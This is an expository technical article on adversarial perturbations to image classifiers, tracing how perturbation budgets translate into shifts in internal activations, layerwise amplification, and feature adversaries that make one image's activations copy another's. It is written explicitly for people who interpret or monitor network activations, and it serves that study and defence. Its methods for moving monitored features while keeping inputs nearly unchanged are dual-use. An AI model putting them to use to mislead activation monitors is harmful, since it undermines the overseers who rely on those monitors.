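# How the size of an adversarial perturbation relates to changes in a neural network's internal activations

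## Perturbation budgets, activations and what theory predicts

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input, kept within a stated budget. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a category such as "snake" or "turtle". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make the classifier mislabel every image they tried with changes people would hardly notice.

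A perturbation also changes the network's activations, the intermediate numbers computed before the label. People who interpret or monitor networks read these numbers directly, so it matters to them how far a perturbation of a given size can push an activation, whether doubling the perturbation doubles the shift, and whether the result still resembles what ordinary inputs produce.

Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit is one of these sums together with its nonlinear function. The sum, including the constant, is the unit's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. "Activation" can also mean the vector of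 all these outputs at one layer. A monitored feature is any internal quantity that someone tracks, such as a single unit, a direction in a layer, or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, which is a model trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary.

We write x for the input, δ for the perturbation and ε for the perturbation budget, the largest allowed change to the input. A monitored feature's sensitivity curve plots the largest change found in that feature against ε. The curve of true maximum changes can never fall as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Theory is more informative about how steeply the curve rises.

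### Norms and budgets

Every budget depends on a norm, a rule for measuring the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each colour value in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the conversion between norms. If all d input values change by the same amount ε∞, the perturbation has Lp size

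ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p),

which for the L2 norm is ε∞√d. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. A budget of 8/255 per value therefore allows an L2 size of up to 0.0314 × 388, or about 12.2. On a 32×32 colour image, with 3,072 values, the same L∞ budget allows only about 1.7. Two experiments with the same L∞ budget can thus differ sevenfold in L2 size merely because one used larger pictures.

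The conversion gives an upper bound on the L2 size of any perturbation within the L∞ budget. It doesn't work in reverse, because an L2 budget of 12.2 also allows changes that the L∞ budget forbids, such as switching 148 values from black to white and leaving the other 150,380 unchanged.

### Aligned and random changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of how such slight changes can affect a network's activations, using a single weighted sum. Suppose a unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. Raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε makes each input increase the sum slightly, by εmn in total. The perturbation's L∞ size is ε regardless of n, but its effect on the sum grows with n.

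With 150,528 inputs, weights of ±0.1 and a step of 0.01 per input, the sum moves by 150,528 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 150, if each step has the same sign as its weight. If the signs of the steps are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by the square root of the number of inputs times the size of one contribution, which is 388 × 0.001, or about 0.4. The two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 sizes, but the first has about 388 times the effect of the second.

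Whether a change of 150 is large depends on how much the unit's activation normally varies. One measure of this is the operating range σ, the standard deviation of a feature's activation over ordinary inputs. If the inputs varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, this unit's σ would be 0.1 × 388, or about 39. The aligned change would then be nearly 4σ and the random one a hundredth of σ. These figures are only a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs do not vary independently.

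A correction to the original argument also leaves the results unchanged when they are measured in σ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that units with more inputs have smaller weights, because engineers scale the starting weights down by about the square root of the number of inputs to keep activations at a steady size. The aligned effect therefore grows like √d, not d. Replacing the ±0.1 weights in the example with ±1/388 reduces the aligned movement from 150 to about 3.9 and the random one to 0.01. The operating range also shrinks to 1, so the aligned movement is still nearly 4σ and the random one a hundredth of σ.

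The factor √d also appears when researchers measure changes in a classifier's decisions instead of its activations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial one to change the decision, provided that the boundary between the classes curves little. If an attacker can search for the worst direction only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m), so when m is 1% of d, the perturbation must be ten times the minimum size. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports a gap of typically the same order for a deep network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Szegedy and colleagues found that 51% of handwritten digit images were still classified correctly after they added random noise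 with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, but that none were after adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size.

Random noise is therefore a poor test of how much a perturbation within a given budget can change activations. A monitored feature that barely moves under random noise of L2 size 12.2 may still move by several times its operating range under an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

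### The first-order prediction

A deep network is not one weighted sum, but near any given input it may behave much like one. Linearisation replaces the network around x with its straight-line approximation. For one monitored feature a, this takes the gradient g, the list of slopes of a with respect to each input value:

a(x + δ) ≈ a(x) + g·δ.

Under an L∞ budget, the best perturbation moves every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its slope, and the feature changes by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient g, and the feature changes by ε times the L2 length of g. The predicted sensitivity curve is therefore a straight line through zero in either norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive both results for the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, but the same algebra applies to any quantity with a gradient.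 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the L∞ step applied to the loss as the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to construct adversarial images.

For a whole layer h, the gradients of its units form the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian J(x), and h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + J(x)δ. In a ReLU network the Jacobian has an explicit form, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write as

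J(x) = W_L · D_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · D_1 · W_1.

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on (its pre-activation is positive) and a 0 for every unit that is off. The formula depends on the input only through the D matrices, so the linear prediction is exact as long as the perturbation switches no unit on or off.

The spectral norm of J, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. It gives the worst-case gain when both the perturbation and the layer's movement are measured in L2. With an L∞ budget, the largest possible change in any single unit is still easy to compute, as ε times the largest row sum of absolute values in J. But finding the largest L2 movement of the whole layer under an L∞ budget is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known even for the linearised network. Adding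 up the single-unit answers generally doesn't work, because one perturbation can rarely line up with the gradients of all units at once.

Researchers therefore search for the best perturbation, usually with projected gradient ascent. This method takes a step that increases the target quantity, pulls the perturbation back inside the budget if it has left it, and repeats. Roth and colleagues proved that, within the region where no unit switches and in the limit of large steps, this procedure amounts to the power method, a standard way to find the direction a matrix stretches most. In their experiments with a seven-layer network, the perturbations it found lined up strongly with the Jacobian's dominant singular vectors. A search can still miss the best perturbation, so a measured sensitivity curve is a lower limit on the true one.

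### An upper limit from the layers' norms

A limit from above comes from the weights alone. A function has Lipschitz bound K if the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between the two inputs. For one layer of weights, the smallest such K in L2 is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. ReLUs never increase distances, and neither does max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small group. The layers act one after the other, so their factors multiply:

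‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W_1‖ · ‖δ‖₂.

Szegedy and colleagues set out this argument in 2013, and a recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), states the bound in the same form. The 2013 paper also calculated the bound for AlexNet, an influential early image classifier with five convolutional layers (which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image) and three fully connected layers. The factors were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected layers. Their product is about 790,000, before any allowance for AlexNet's normalisation steps. Under this bound, an input change of L2 size 1 could move the output by up to 790,000. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) calculated a bound of 36 million for AlexNet and then tightened it to 5.5 million.

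Activations move far less in practice than the bound allows. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with measurements on the convolutional layers of one trained AlexNet. The bound was 2,510. They then computed the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each of 500 photographs, which gives the worst-case gain for very small perturbations, and the largest value was 1.44. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the largest ratio of the distance between activations to the distance between images was 0.0073.

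They name two causes for the gap. A layer usually can't produce the direction that the next layer stretches most, so the maximum factors never occur together. ReLUs and pooling also shrink distances, while the bound assumes only that they don't increase distances. To test the effect of the ReLUs, Zou and colleagues removed them and compared random pairs again. The largest ratio rose about twelvefold in AlexNet, and from 0.048 to 1,100 in the deeper GoogLeNet.

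The Lipschitz bound has to hold for every possible input, and Roth and colleagues observe that this can make it arbitrarily loose. An ideal classifier would be flat within each class and change abruptly between classes. Its Lipschitz constant would be set by those abrupt changes, even though there may be no data where they occur.

The mismatch is extreme in language models. Most of them are transformers, whose central operation, self-attention, combines information from different positions in a text. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture to give it a finite bound and constrained the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model matched an ordinary model's accuracy only once its bound reached 10^264. Its largest activation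 on a batch of 393,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process) was 160. The size of an activation doesn't measure how much the network amplifies a perturbation, but a maximum this small suggests that the network operates far from its worst case.

A small bound would still be useful, because it would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget can move the activations far. A large bound doesn't show whether they can move far, as Szegedy and colleagues stressed. For most trained networks the product bound is too large to predict a sensitivity curve, and only measurement can show how much a perturbation grows from layer to layer.

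### How a response bends

A unit with one input shows how both predictions can fail. Let

a(x) = ReLU(10x − 0.5) − ReLU(10x − 1.5),

and start from x = 0. Both ReLUs are off there, so the output is 0. It stays at 0 until x reaches 0.05, where the first ReLU switches on. From there it climbs with slope 10 and reaches 1 at x = 0.15. At that point the second ReLU switches on and cancels any further growth, and the output remains at 1 for good.

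| Budget ε | Linear prediction | Actual largest change | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The slope at x = 0 is zero, so linearisation predicts no change in the response at any budget. Doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the response from zero to half its maximum, but doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30 has no further effect. If the input started at x = 0.1, the linear prediction would be correct up to a budget of 0.05 and too high beyond that.

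The product bound has a slope of 20, twice the function's steepest slope, because of the mismatch between layers described above. The first layer sends x to two sums that rise together, and the second layer subtracts one from the other. The second layer stretches its input most when the two sums move in opposite directions, which the first layer can never make them do.

#### Units switching on and off

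A full network has thousands of such switches at different distances from the starting point. Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, show that none of them can flip in a network with one hidden layer if ε is smaller than the smallest absolute pre-activation divided by the largest row sum of absolute weights. This limit is usually tiny. For the unit with 150,528 weights of ±0.1, the row sum is about 15,000, so even with a pre-activation as large as 1, the unit is guaranteed to stay linear only up to an ε of about 0.00007, a sixtieth of one brightness step.

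Beyond that point the network is no longer exactly linear, though it may remain nearly so. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, calculate, layer by layer, the interval within which each pre-activation must stay for a given budget. A ReLU is linear if its interval lies wholly above or wholly below zero, so only units whose interval straddles zero add error to a linear approximation. A larger budget widens the intervals, so more of them straddle zero. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) shows that the bounds on a layer's gain rise with the size of the perturbation and approach the spectral norm of the full weight matrix, because more of the units that were off at the starting point can turn on.

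In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every point along a line where a network changes from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to lines running from an image to the same image perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. These lines crossed many pieces, generally more than lines of equal length in random directions. In one set of comparisons, the median ratio was 1.36, with the middle half of cases between 0.99 and 1.76. Gradients along the lines to the perturbed images differed from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the linear explanation of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption.

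Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the first-order term closely predicted the average damage from attacks. The two findings are compatible because a feature's movement depends only on the part of the gradient that lies along the perturbation. That part can stay nearly the same while a gradient over thousands of inputs changes greatly in all the other directions. A prediction can also be accurate on average over many images but poor for a single image. Linearisation may therefore be adequate for comparing networks or choosing a direction of attack, but it is much less reliable for predicting how one feature will move on one image.

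Activations can change either less or more than in proportion to the perturbation as it grows. Zou and colleagues perturbed a photograph along the direction that AlexNet stretched most. The activation change per unit of perturbation dropped quickly as the step grew, and was far below its starting value by the time the step was large enough to change the label. Roth and colleagues recalculated the Jacobian at increasing distances from an image. In a normally trained network, its largest singular value grew with distance, so some directions had higher gain there than any direction had at the image itself.

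#### Normalisation

Many networks also rescale each layer's activations by their overall size, so the same perturbation can have very different effects depending on how active the layer already was. One version divides the vector h by (c + ‖h‖²)^γ, where c is a small constant and γ is often 0.5. Suppose that the other units in a layer have a combined L2 size of 10 and that c is negligible. Raising one unit from 0 to 10 takes its normalised value from 0 to 0.71, but raising it by another 10 takes it only to 0.89. Every other unit's normalised value shrinks, although its own input has not changed. When all activations are close to zero, the division instead amplifies changes. Szegedy and colleagues give the limit on this gain as c^(−γ), which is 100 for c = 0.0001 and γ = 0.5.

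#### The best direction changes with the budget

The best perturbation direction can change abruptly as the budget grows, even for a feature with only two inputs. An example is a = x₁ + ReLU(10x₂ − 0.5), starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0 with an L2 budget. The ReLU is off at the start, so for small budgets the best perturbation changes only x₁. At a budget of about 0.055, switching the ReLU on starts to increase a more, and the best direction jumps by 84 degrees, almost entirely onto x₂. At a budget of 0.1, the old direction increases a by 0.1 and the new one by about 0.5.

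The same limit applies to Roth and colleagues' result, which links the best perturbation to the direction the Jacobian stretches most. The result is exact only for budgets too small to switch any unit on or off, and it holds approximately while the Jacobian stays roughly constant. Once the Jacobian changes, the best direction can change too. Scaling up a single perturbation may therefore understate the response at other budgets, so a sensitivity curve requires a new search at each value of ε.

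### What it means for an activation to look natural

The size of an activation change does not determine whether the resulting state is ordinary. To judge that, researchers compare the activations with the natural distribution, which is the distribution of activations that unperturbed inputs produce at the same layer. The weakest criterion requires each unit to stay within its range on ordinary inputs, for instance within a few standard deviations of its mean. A stricter one, joint probability, rules out a state where one unit is high and another low if the two always rise together on ordinary inputs, even if each value is normal on its own. A third criterion, closeness to natural neighbours, requires the activation vector to lie near vectors that actual ordinary inputs have produced. The strictest requires that some real, unperturbed input would produce the same activation vector.

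## How a perturbation grows from layer to layer in image classifiers

Lipschitz bounds limit how much a perturbation can grow inside a network, but they are far too loose to predict how much a particular perturbation will grow. Researchers measure this growth by running a clean image and its perturbed copy through the same classifier and comparing the activations at each layer.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, made this comparison with a relative measure. If f_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l for a clean image x, and x′ is the perturbed image, the relative change is

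E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖.

E_l uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. If a layer's clean activations add up to 1,000 and the perturbation shifts them by 200 in total, E_l is 0.2. If the perturbed image switched on a completely different set of units with the same total activity, E_l would be 2. A rise in E_l from the pixels to the top of the network means the perturbation has grown relative to the signal, which Liao and colleagues call error amplification.

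Dividing the change in activations by the clean activations makes layers of different sizes comparable, but it ignores how much those activations normally vary. If a unit with a mean of 100 and a normal variation (σ) of 1 shifts by 2, the relative change is only 2%, but the unit has moved by 2σ. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still uses this ratio, averaging an L2 version over batches of data to score how vulnerable each layer is.

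### Less change in the pixels, almost as much at the top

Liao and colleagues trained denoisers to protect Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. A denoiser is a network that estimates the original image from an attacked one before the classifier processes it. The denoisers' training set contained 210,000 attacked images, with L∞ budgets between 1 and 16 brightness steps out of 255.

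Two of the denoisers learned to minimise the remaining pixel error. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it. The other, DUNET, has extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. The attacks in this table used the gradients of Inception v3 but ignored the denoiser.

| Image given to the classifier | Pixel error, budget 4 | Accuracy, budget 4 | Pixel error, budget 16 | Accuracy, budget 16 |
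|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Attacked, then autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| Attacked, then DUNET | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

DUNET removed 62% of the pixel error at a perturbation budget of 16, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. At a budget of 4, the autoencoder more than tripled accuracy even though it doubled the pixel error. It probably discarded much of the adversarial pattern along with other fine detail, since it also cut accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%.

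To explain the mismatch, Liao and colleagues plotted E_l through the layers of Inception v3, averaged over 30 randomly chosen attacked images with a budget of 16. They compared these images with the same ones after DUNET had processed them, and with images containing Gaussian noise. The DUNET images started with much less change in the pixels, but the change grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was far above the level for random noise and close to that for untreated attacked images.

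Removing most of a perturbation's pixel size can therefore leave most of its effect on the top layer. However, the perturbation DUNET leaves behind is not the one an attacker with a smaller budget would choose, so the comparison doesn't show how the top-layer effect changes with the attacker's budget. The 30 images also came from an attack on three classifiers at once, so the curves illustrate the low accuracies in the table but don't account for them exactly. DUNET did help against attacks computed on a different classifier, Inception v4, raising accuracy at budget 16 from 41.0% to 55.7%.

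Liao and colleagues then trained a denoiser to restore the classifier's logits, the class scores that it turns into probabilities. This denoiser's images had more pixel noise than the attacked images, but they changed the final layer about as much as random noise did. Accuracy rose to 75.2% at budget 4 and 69.2% at budget 16.

The denoiser worked only against attacks that did not account for it. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255. The denoiser had reduced the effect of the perturbations it was trained on, but others within the same budget still caused misclassification.

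### Alignment with the directions that layers stretch

Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, looked for the reason that adversarial changes outgrow random ones. They studied two residual networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. A residual network consists of units that each compute a correction and add it to their own input:

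x_(k+1) = ReLU(x_k + R_k(x_k)).

ResNet-110 has three stages of 18 such units. For each of ten test images, Rothauge and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to make a perturbation that changed the label, and also made random noise of the same magnitude. They measured the difference from the clean activations after every unit, adjusted for the number of activations.

In the first two stages, both random and adversarial perturbations mostly grew, but the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end.

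The singular value decomposition of a unit's Jacobian helps to explain the difference. It gives a set of perpendicular input directions v_i, each with a stretch factor s_i, its singular value. If the perturbation arriving at the unit has a component α_i along each v_i, then to first order the outgoing perturbation has L2 size

√(α_1²s_1² + α_2²s_2² + …).

The same unit can shrink one perturbation and amplify another, depending on their directions. Suppose a unit stretches one direction fivefold and shrinks all others to 0.8 of their length. A perturbation with 1% of its squared length along the stretched direction leaves the unit at √(0.01 × 25 + 0.99 × 0.64), or 0.94, times its original size. With 50% along that direction, it leaves at about 3.6 times its original size.

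In the real networks, most singular values of ordinary units were close to 1, and some were larger. Fewer exceeded 1 towards the end of the third stage, so a perturbation had fewer directions to grow in. The adversarial perturbations still grew there because they lined up with the most-stretched direction much more closely in the final unit than in earlier units. The random perturbations didn't line up in this way.

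*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* describes a layer with a spectral norm above 1 as amplifying the incoming perturbation. But Rothauge and colleagues found that random perturbations shrank in one stage even though its units had singular values above 1.

Linearisation predicted the change across each unit well, although it can be inaccurate across a whole network. Predicting the change across one unit is easier because the calculation starts from the actual perturbation reaching that unit, so errors from earlier layers don't build up.

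Rothauge and colleagues did not determine why the alignment appears so late or how far it depends on the attack. Part of the answer may be that an attacker computes the gradient at the input by working backwards through the Jacobians of all the layers, which gives extra weight to directions that later layers stretch. Roth and colleagues add that a single gradient step is generally a poor approximation of the direction the network stretches most, and that repeated steps approximate it better. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, so an iterative attack could produce a different pattern of growth.

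### Large hidden changes that barely affect the label

An attacker can also target a hidden layer directly. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used the linear approximation to search for a single perturbation that would strongly change a chosen layer's activations on 64 photographs at once. They then added this perturbation, limited to 10 brightness steps in L∞ norm, to 50,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how many predicted labels changed.

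In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional classifier, the perturbation built for one early layer had a gain of 785 at that layer and changed 60% of the labels. Perturbations built for two later layers had larger gains, 1,275 and 3,064, but changed fewer labels, 33% and 52%. These gains are not relative to the size of the clean activations, so some of the difference in gain between layers may come from the scale of their activations.

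Part of a change in a classifier's hidden activations may not affect its output. The final layer computes weighted sums of the last hidden activations, and a change that leaves those sums the same has no effect on the class scores. For example, if a score depends only on the difference between two units, raising both by 5 leaves it unchanged. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) formalizes this by separating a network's total expansion of perturbations at the last hidden layer from the expansion visible in its output. Someone who monitors hidden features may therefore find a large shift in an image that the classifier still labels correctly.

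### Noise in the feature maps

A single number for each layer can't show where in the image the activations change. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared feature maps of clean and attacked photographs from the middle of ResNet-50, a residual network trained on ImageNet. A feature map is the grid of activations that a convolutional filter produces across the positions of an image. The attack had a perturbation budget of 16.

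In a clean photograph of a digital clock, a randomly selected feature map was active mainly over informative parts of the image. The adversarial perturbation altered that activity and added activity across irrelevant regions, and the network labelled the attacked image "space heater". Xie and colleagues' other examples show the same pattern.

This evidence is visual. Xie and colleagues write that the noise is hard to measure, and harder to compare between networks, because changing the architecture or training alters the size and distribution of all the features. They describe the noise as growing gradually through the network, but they cite Liao and colleagues for this and do not measure it layer by layer themselves.

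They also tested the idea indirectly by adding four blocks to a ResNet-152 to smooth its feature maps and training the network on attacked images. The blocks raised accuracy under a ten-step attack with a budget of 16 from 52.5% to 55.7%. The gain suggests that noise in the feature maps causes some of the errors, but the blocks were trained together with all the other layers, so they may also have changed what the rest of the network learned.

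### Steady growth or a few large steps

Liao and colleagues' averaged curves suggest steady amplification, but averaging can hide jumps in individual images. If 30 images each had one tenfold jump, each at a different layer, the averaged curve would still climb gradually. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Few Large Shifts* that most of the growth happens at a small number of transitions between layers.

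They tested this by comparing the activations of clean and perturbed images directly. If z_k is the vector of activations at stage k and D_k its number of entries, the change at that stage and its growth to the next are

d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖₂² / D_k,

A_k = d_(k+1) / (d_k + 0.0001).

The small constant prevents division by a number near zero. Because d_k is a mean squared change, an A_k of 4 means the typical change per activation doubles.

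The comparison covered two residual networks and two VGG networks, each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Yun and colleagues measured A_k for harmless changes to the images (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise). They set a limit for each transition at the mean of these values plus three standard deviations, then applied four kinds of attack.

On average over the 12 combinations, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more transitions, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed images. The 3.6% is low almost by design, because the limit was set three standard deviations above the harmless average, so the 87.5% is the informative figure. In attacked images, the largest A_k made up 70% of the sum of all A_k values on average, compared with 12.5% if eight transitions had equal values.

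There is strong evidence that attacks cause unusual growth somewhere in the network. Flips and crops are an imperfect comparison because they alter pixels far more than an attack does, and Zou and colleagues found that larger changes grow proportionally less in AlexNet. But random noise, like flips and crops, rarely exceeded the limits.

The evidence for concentration is weaker, because the 70% figure comes from adding growth factors even though they multiply. Suppose the mean squared change d_k doubles at seven transitions and grows twentyfold at an eighth. The large step makes up 20/34, or 59%, of the sum, but the seven doublings together multiply d_k by 128, far more than the large step does.

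Yun and colleagues also report the concentration only for attacks, so it is unclear whether harmless changes grow more evenly. Unlike E_l, d_k is not relative to the size of the clean activations. If one layer has larger activations than the layer before it, A_k will be large there for any change to the image. Using a separate limit for each transition corrects for this, but the 70% figure does not.

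The location of the largest step varied as well:

| Dataset | Residual networks | VGG networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Last hidden layer to logits | Last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth residual stage | Fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet | Third to fourth residual stage | Pixels to first block |

The late jump that Rothauge and colleagues found is therefore common but not universal. Yun and colleagues say their hypothesis depends on the setting.

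The pattern across layers also depends on the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count the active features at several layers of a ResNet-18. Under projected gradient attacks, the count was 1.1 to 1.4 times its clean value through the first three stages and 2.8 times at the fourth. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, it was about 1.3 times in the earlier layers and only 1.02 times at the fourth stage. In Rothauge and colleagues' networks, however, the same method did produce a late jump in the size of the activation change. The two measures can differ because a perturbation can strengthen features that are already active without activating new ones.

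Growth can be more gradual in other architectures. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared clean and attacked images in ViT-B, a transformer-based image classifier. The effects stayed within a small share of neurons in layers 0 to 2, and the activations then diverged gradually through layers 3 to 8. The paper measured this divergence by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of activation vectors and so would not show a sudden change in their length.

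## Making one image's activations copy another's

An attacker can also choose the values that a network's activations move toward, whereas the attacks described so far only push them away from their clean values. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) perturbed one photograph until its activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. They called such perturbed images feature adversaries. Because the copied activations came from a real image, the experiment also tests whether a perturbed image's activations can resemble natural ones.

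### The objective and the search

The source, x_s, is the image that the attacker changes, and the guide, x_g, is the image whose activations the attacker wants to copy. If h(x) is the vector of activations at the chosen layer, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that

minimises ‖h(x_s + δ) − h(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This objective does not use the class label. Like projected gradient ascent, the search recalculates the gradient at each step and stays within the budget, but its steps reduce the distance to the guide's activations.

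Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Its input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values. Conv2, its second convolutional layer, has 186,624 activations, and FC7, its last hidden layer, has 4,096.

Sabour and colleagues first took 100 random pairs of source and guide images and perturbed each source so that its FC7 activations copied the guide's, changing no pixel by more than 10 brightness steps out of 255. CaffeNet never gave the perturbed image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Other networks attacked the same way, including GoogLeNet and a VGG network, gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. Images perturbed for one network also fooled the others 54% of the time on average, but the others usually gave a label different from the guide's, so the match is largely specific to the network under attack.

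The copying is also specific to the layer. Images reconstructed from a perturbed image's early-layer activations still resembled the source, while those reconstructed from higher layers resembled the guide.

### How close each budget comes

The table gives the distance between the perturbed image's activations and the guide's, as a share of the original distance between the source's activations and the guide's. A value of 1 would mean the perturbation brought the activations no closer to the guide's, and 0 would mean they match exactly.

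| Layer | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 | ε = 20 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC7 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Conv2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In FC7, the first five brightness steps close 68% of the gap, the next five close another 20 percentage points, and the last fifteen add only 7. The curve flattens because little distance is left to close, not because larger budgets have stopped affecting FC7. A perturbation chosen to move the activations as far as possible in any direction might move them well past the guide's.

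These figures therefore give a lower bound on how far a perturbation of a given size can move the activations, not a full sensitivity curve. If the source and guide activations are 100 units apart and the perturbed activations end up 12 units from the guide's, the perturbation has moved them at least 88 units. A perturbation limit of 10 out of 255 is thus enough to move the FC7 activations by most of the distance between those of two unrelated photographs.

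In Conv2 the gap shrinks by 21 percentage points at a budget of 5, then by a further 13, 9, 7 and 5 points as the budget rises to 25. This is slower than in FC7 but faster than the pixel distance would shrink. If source and guide differed by 100 brightness steps at every pixel, a budget of 5 would leave 95% of the pixel distance and a budget of 25 would leave 75%. In Conv2 the same budgets leave 79% and 45% of the gap, so two convolutional layers already give the attacker a considerable advantage.

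Conv2 is harder to copy than FC7 partly because it has more activations than the image has input values. Matching all of them comes close to reproducing the guide image, which would exceed the perturbation budget. Matching FC7 constrains the image much less, since there are about 38 input values for each activation. Each Conv2 activation also depends on only a small patch of the image, so changes to fewer pixels can add up to shift it.

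The number of activations can't be the whole explanation. Norm2, a pooled and normalised version of Conv2, has less than a quarter as many activations as Conv2, yet its remaining distances are almost identical. Conv3 has more activations than Norm2, but the search got closer to the guide there. Depth also seems to matter, which is consistent with perturbations growing from layer to layer.

### Perturbations from the linearised network

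Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by networks behaving too linearly. If that explanation covered feature adversaries, an attacker should be able to find them without consulting the real network after the first step. Sabour and colleagues therefore replaced the network with its linearisation at the source image and solved

minimise ‖h(x_s) + J(x_s)δ − h(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

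where J(x_s) is the layer's Jacobian at the source. They then measured how close the resulting images came to the guide in FC7. The remaining distance never fell below 80%, whereas the search on the real network had reached 32% with a budget of only 5. Nor did a larger budget guarantee a closer match, because a better solution for the linearised network can be a worse one for the real network.

The likely cause of the failure is that the perturbation switches many units on or off, after which the slopes calculated at the source image no longer apply. The search on the real network accounts for this by recalculating the gradient as it goes. A shortage of input values to adjust is an unlikely cause, because there are many of them for each activation in FC7.

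In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) ran a similar search on ImageBind, a newer model whose image-processing part is a transformer with 630 million parameters. ImageBind turns each image into an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers. They set no fixed limit on the pixel changes, which still remained too small to notice. As they moved in a straight line from the original image to the perturbed one, the embedding's cosine similarity to the embedding of each of those two images changed roughly linearly.

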